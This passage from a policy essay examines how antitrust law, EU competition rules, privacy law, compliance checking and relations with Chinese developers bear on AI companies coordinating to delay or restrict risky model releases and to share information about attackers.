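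- agreeing to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, after written notice to the Justice Department

Under the bill, companies would have to prove that all but an insubstantial part of their purpose was safety. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. The bill would allow companies to agree on a common threshold but would not require them to follow one. It would also keep the companies' notices from the public, so customers denied access under an agreement might never learn its terms.

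The bill's exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts. A company that sends others evidence about a banned account is sharing information if each recipient decides for itself what to do, but a court might see a boycott if they all agree to refuse the same customer.

The Just Security article, whose writers contributed to the bill through the Law Reform Institute, describes fear of antitrust law as a central reason that companies cooperate so little. Others doubt this, including the lawyer Miller, who argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both views may be right, since a cautious company lawyer can block an exchange that a court would have allowed.

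AI companies have also asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These suspicions are hard to dismiss because two companies that agree to keep prices high face the same incentives as the developers in the two-developer example, with 3 each for cooperating and 4 for cheating, but their customers pay for the gain and nobody is safer. An agreement looks less like a cartel if it applies only to models that fail an independent test, expires on a fixed date and leaves prices alone.

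The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group of competition experts consulted in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance is easier to change than a statute, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits or from claims under state law.

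An American exemption would not apply in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies are based. It exempts agreements that meet four conditions: they improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more lenient about technical standards if participation is open, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access to the standard is fair. A shared vetting standard could meet those terms, but a binding promise to withhold models would have to qualify for the Article 101 exemption.

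### Users' privacy

To recognise the same attacker across their services, companies would need to exchange details such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Comparing hashes lets two companies check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. But changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, so this works better for copied attack scripts than for ordinary conversation.

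A mistaken warning about an account does more harm when several companies act on it. If a company shared a list of 24,000 suspicious accounts and 1% of the entries were wrong, 240 innocent customers could lose access to every major model. A warning may also name a customer whose API key was stolen and used by an attacker. Developers could reduce the harm by sharing the reason for each warning, giving it an expiry date and letting the customer contest it.

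The Senate bill would lift only antitrust liability, so privacy law would still apply. In the EU, companies need a legal basis for sharing personal data. Preventing fraud and protecting networks count as legitimate interests under the General Data Protection Regulation, but companies may share only what is necessary for those purposes. Short lists of technical indicators are therefore easier to justify sharing than copies of conversations.

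### Checking that others comply

Competitors can easily detect a general release by opening an account. They can't easily see whether a company has admitted unsuitable people to a restricted programme or loosened its classifiers for an important customer. A developer could therefore appear to keep an agreement while taking the sales that others had given up.

Amodei proposes to solve this with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have much the same access as employees and would check whether a company kept its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord also calls for external audits. To monitor an access agreement, the evaluators would need to see approved applications, changes to safeguards and the results of capability tests, and to have permission to report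 a breach to the other companies.

Rival developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's public models (Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025)). Testing unreleased models would reveal more about compliance but also more about each company's plans, so companies may find a neutral tester easier to accept.

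### Developers in China

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and the Senate bill treats Chinese companies as a threat that American companies should counter together. Yet Z.ai and Moonshot are in the same position as the third developer in the example, so an agreement without them is most useful in the months before they catch up.

The political climate makes it difficult to include Chinese developers in an agreement. US agencies accuse six of them, including Z.ai and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. American companies would also need to know what export controls allow them to tell a Chinese competitor. Meserole (2026), in *Written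 Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress for clear guidance on export controls and antitrust law, even for sharing within the industry.

American and Chinese developers might still reach a narrow agreement in which each promises a delay like Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3, or perhaps a longer one, without exchanging technical secrets. Anyone could check the publication date, but not which defenders had received the model or how carefully the developer had tested it. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. It could carry an urgent warning about a model that is already public, even if the companies never agree on when to release models.
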